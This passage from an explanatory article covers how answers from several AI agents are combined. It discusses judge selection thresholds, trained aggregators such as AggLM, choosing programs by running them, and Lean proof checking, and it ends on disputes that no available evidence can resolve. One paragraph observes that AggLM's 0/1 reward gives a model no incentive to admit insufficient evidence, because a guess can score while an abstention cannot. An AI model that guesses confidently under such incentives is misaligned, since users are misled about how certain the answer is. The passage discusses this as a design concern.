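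AggAgent did better when it wrote its own answer than when it had to choose one run's answer, especially on long reports. But in Maryanskyy's experiment, a judge panel's choices beat newly written replies. The theory behind that experiment, the "selection bottleneck", explains when a mixed team is worth having.

Let M be the average quality of a team's replies and O the expected quality of its best reply. A selector's quality s is the share of the gap between them that it captures. A random choice has s = 0, and always choosing the best reply has s = 1. If a team of identical models produces replies of quality μ, the mixed team does better only if s exceeds

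s* = (μ − M)/(O − M).

Suppose replies from the mixed team average 6 out of 10, its best reply averages 9, and the identical team scores 7. The threshold is (7 − 6)/(9 − 6), or one third, so the mixed team outscores the identical team if the judge captures half the gap between the average and best replies. A pilot study estimated the threshold at about 0.57. In this theory, blending the replies into one has a selection quality of about zero, because the other replies weaken the best one.

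The formula assumes that selecting among copies of one model gains nothing. This was true of Maryanskyy's 42 tasks, which included fiction, policy and software design, because independent judges couldn't tell the copies' replies apart, but it doesn't hold for questions with definite answers. On one search benchmark, GLM-4.7-Flash answered 27% of questions correctly in a single run, but at least one of eight runs was right on 59%. A good selector could therefore raise accuracy considerably, even though all eight runs used the same model.

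The experiments also differ in what the aggregator could do. Maryanskyy's aggregator wrote a blended reply in a single pass, while AggAgent could check disputed claims against the records. Selecting one reply seems safer when one is likely to be entirely right, as with a proof. Writing a new reply is better when the correct pieces are spread across several replies, if the aggregator can verify them.

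Selection can also help when the agents' sources contradict each other. In *Multi-LLM Verification for Question Answering under Conflicting Contexts*, Rakshit and Flanigan (2025) improved answers in this situation by choosing the best reply from different models. Requiring an explanation for the choice didn't always make the answers better.

### Training the aggregator

Most aggregators are general models following a prompt. According to *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to solve a problem from the question alone, so it doesn't explicitly teach the model to combine several attempts. The remedy is to include the attempts in some of the training prompts.

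Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model called AggLM in this way. It read eight solutions to a mathematics problem, wrote its own, and received a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. These are the results on two competitions from 2025, with all eight solutions coming from the untrained version of the same model:

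| Method | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 35.7% | 22.8% |
| Majority vote | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Aggregator before training | 44.9% | 27.9% |
| Aggregator after training | 50.0% | 32.1% |
| At least one solution correct | 61.4% | 44.3% |

Each competition has only 30 problems, but AggLM also beat voting on the two 2024 competitions. Its gains over voting were largest when the solutions were most divided. When most of them agreed, AggLM did about as well as voting.

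The gain from training depended on the mix of examples. Training only on problems where the most common answer was wrong raised the AIME score from 44.9% to 46.1%. Training on every available problem, including the majority where the most common answer was right, raised it to 46.7%. The 50.0% result came from training on all the problems where the most common answer was wrong, plus half as many where it was right.

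In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) train the agents and the aggregator together in a system called ParaGator. It rewards a group of attempts if at least one is right, and rewards the aggregator if its final answer is correct. The attempts become more varied, so the aggregator faces more contradictions but has a better chance of finding a correct solution. Aggarwal and colleagues report better results than existing parallel methods on competition mathematics and science questions.

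AggLM's reward gives a model no incentive to report that the evidence is insufficient to settle a dispute. An abstention and a wrong answer both earn 0, while a guess has some chance of earning 1. A designer who wants honest abstentions would have to score a wrong answer lower than an abstention.

### Running the programs

If two agents write different programs for the same task, the aggregator can run them. *S∗* (2025) describes a method that asks a model for inputs on which the two programs are likely to behave differently, runs both on those inputs and uses the results to choose between them. For example, two programs that sort a list might agree until the list contains a repeated number, which one of them drops. Running both on such a list shows that difference. *S∗* also reports that a model judge that only read the code often mispredicted a program's behavior.

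Running a program shows its output, but the aggregator still has to know what the output should be. A common approach is to have a model write tests with expected outputs, then choose the program that passes the most. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes a version that generates M tests for each of N programs, then runs every program on all N × M tests. This works only if most expected outputs are correct and the tests separate good programs from bad ones. If three of four agents misread the task in the same way, and the tests written for their programs repeat the misreading, those programs could pass most of the tests, and the aggregator would again choose a program with the shared error.

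### Checking a proof by computer

For mathematics, the strongest outside check is a proof assistant such as Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a model translates the question and the proposed answer into Lean, another component checks that the translation means the same as the original, and a prover writes a formal proof for Lean to verify.

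*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tested this on 630 competition mathematics problems, each with eight sampled answers. The system returned an answer if Lean accepted a proof of it within eight attempts, and otherwise returned the majority answer. With the weak solver Qwen3.5-0.8B, accuracy rose from 52.9% to as much as 59.8%. With Qwen3.5-9B, which already scored 94.1% by majority vote, it rose by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, because the provers succeeded mostly on problems the solver already answered consistently.

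Between 0.7% and 1.2% of the answers that Lean accepted were wrong. Lean had verified the proofs correctly, but the formal statements didn't match the original questions. The agents can therefore disagree about how to translate a question into a formal statement instead of about its answer. In *TheoremForge* (2026), seven judge models checked whether formal statements matched the originals. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate was 36% if one judge's approval was enough and 16% if every judge had to approve.

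Some systems use a check that takes less compute but proves less. *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (2026) selects answers partly by whether Lean accepts the formal statement as well formed, because single attempts at a full proof succeeded too rarely. But "the answer is 3" and "the answer is 4" can both be well formed, so this check can't settle a direct contradiction.

In the case of the three checkers, a formal proof of lemma 2 would show that B is wrong to call it false. B could still be right that the written argument has a gap, because the formal proof may take a different route. A formal proof that lemma 2 is false would confirm B's verdict. If the prover finds neither proof within its budget, the aggregator learns little, since a true lemma can be hard to prove.

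### Disputes that no available evidence can settle

If two agents are each right 80% of the time and give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, their weights cancel and each answer has a 50% chance of being right. Ai and colleagues' theorem implies that no rule can do better than a coin toss if it has only those votes and accuracies. The aggregator needs more evidence, such as a trace, a source or a test, which it may not be able to get. For example, if each agent quotes a different figure from a database that the aggregator can't open, searching the agents' records may show only that both quoted their source faithfully.

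Other disputes would remain even if the aggregator had access to everything. Suppose lemma 2 holds for every natural number except zero. A counts the natural numbers from one and accepts the lemma, while B counts from zero and rejects it. Lean can prove A's version and refute B's, but it can't determine which one the author meant. *Counting by the Book* (2026), which used Lean to verify the counting of Alaska's ranked-choice elections, had the same limitation. Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the proofs, and Lean could check them however they were produced, but people still had to judge whether the definitions captured what was intended. Disputes about values would remain too, since two agents can agree on every medical fact about two patients and still disagree about which one should get the only ventilator.

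An aggregator can still give a useful answer by stating what the verdict depends on. If lemma 2 is the only point in dispute, the aggregator could write, "The proof is valid if the natural numbers start at one, but lemma 2 fails if they include zero." It then avoids contradicting itself or inventing agreement, and the author learns which definition to settle. A user who needs a single verdict immediately must rely on a fallback.
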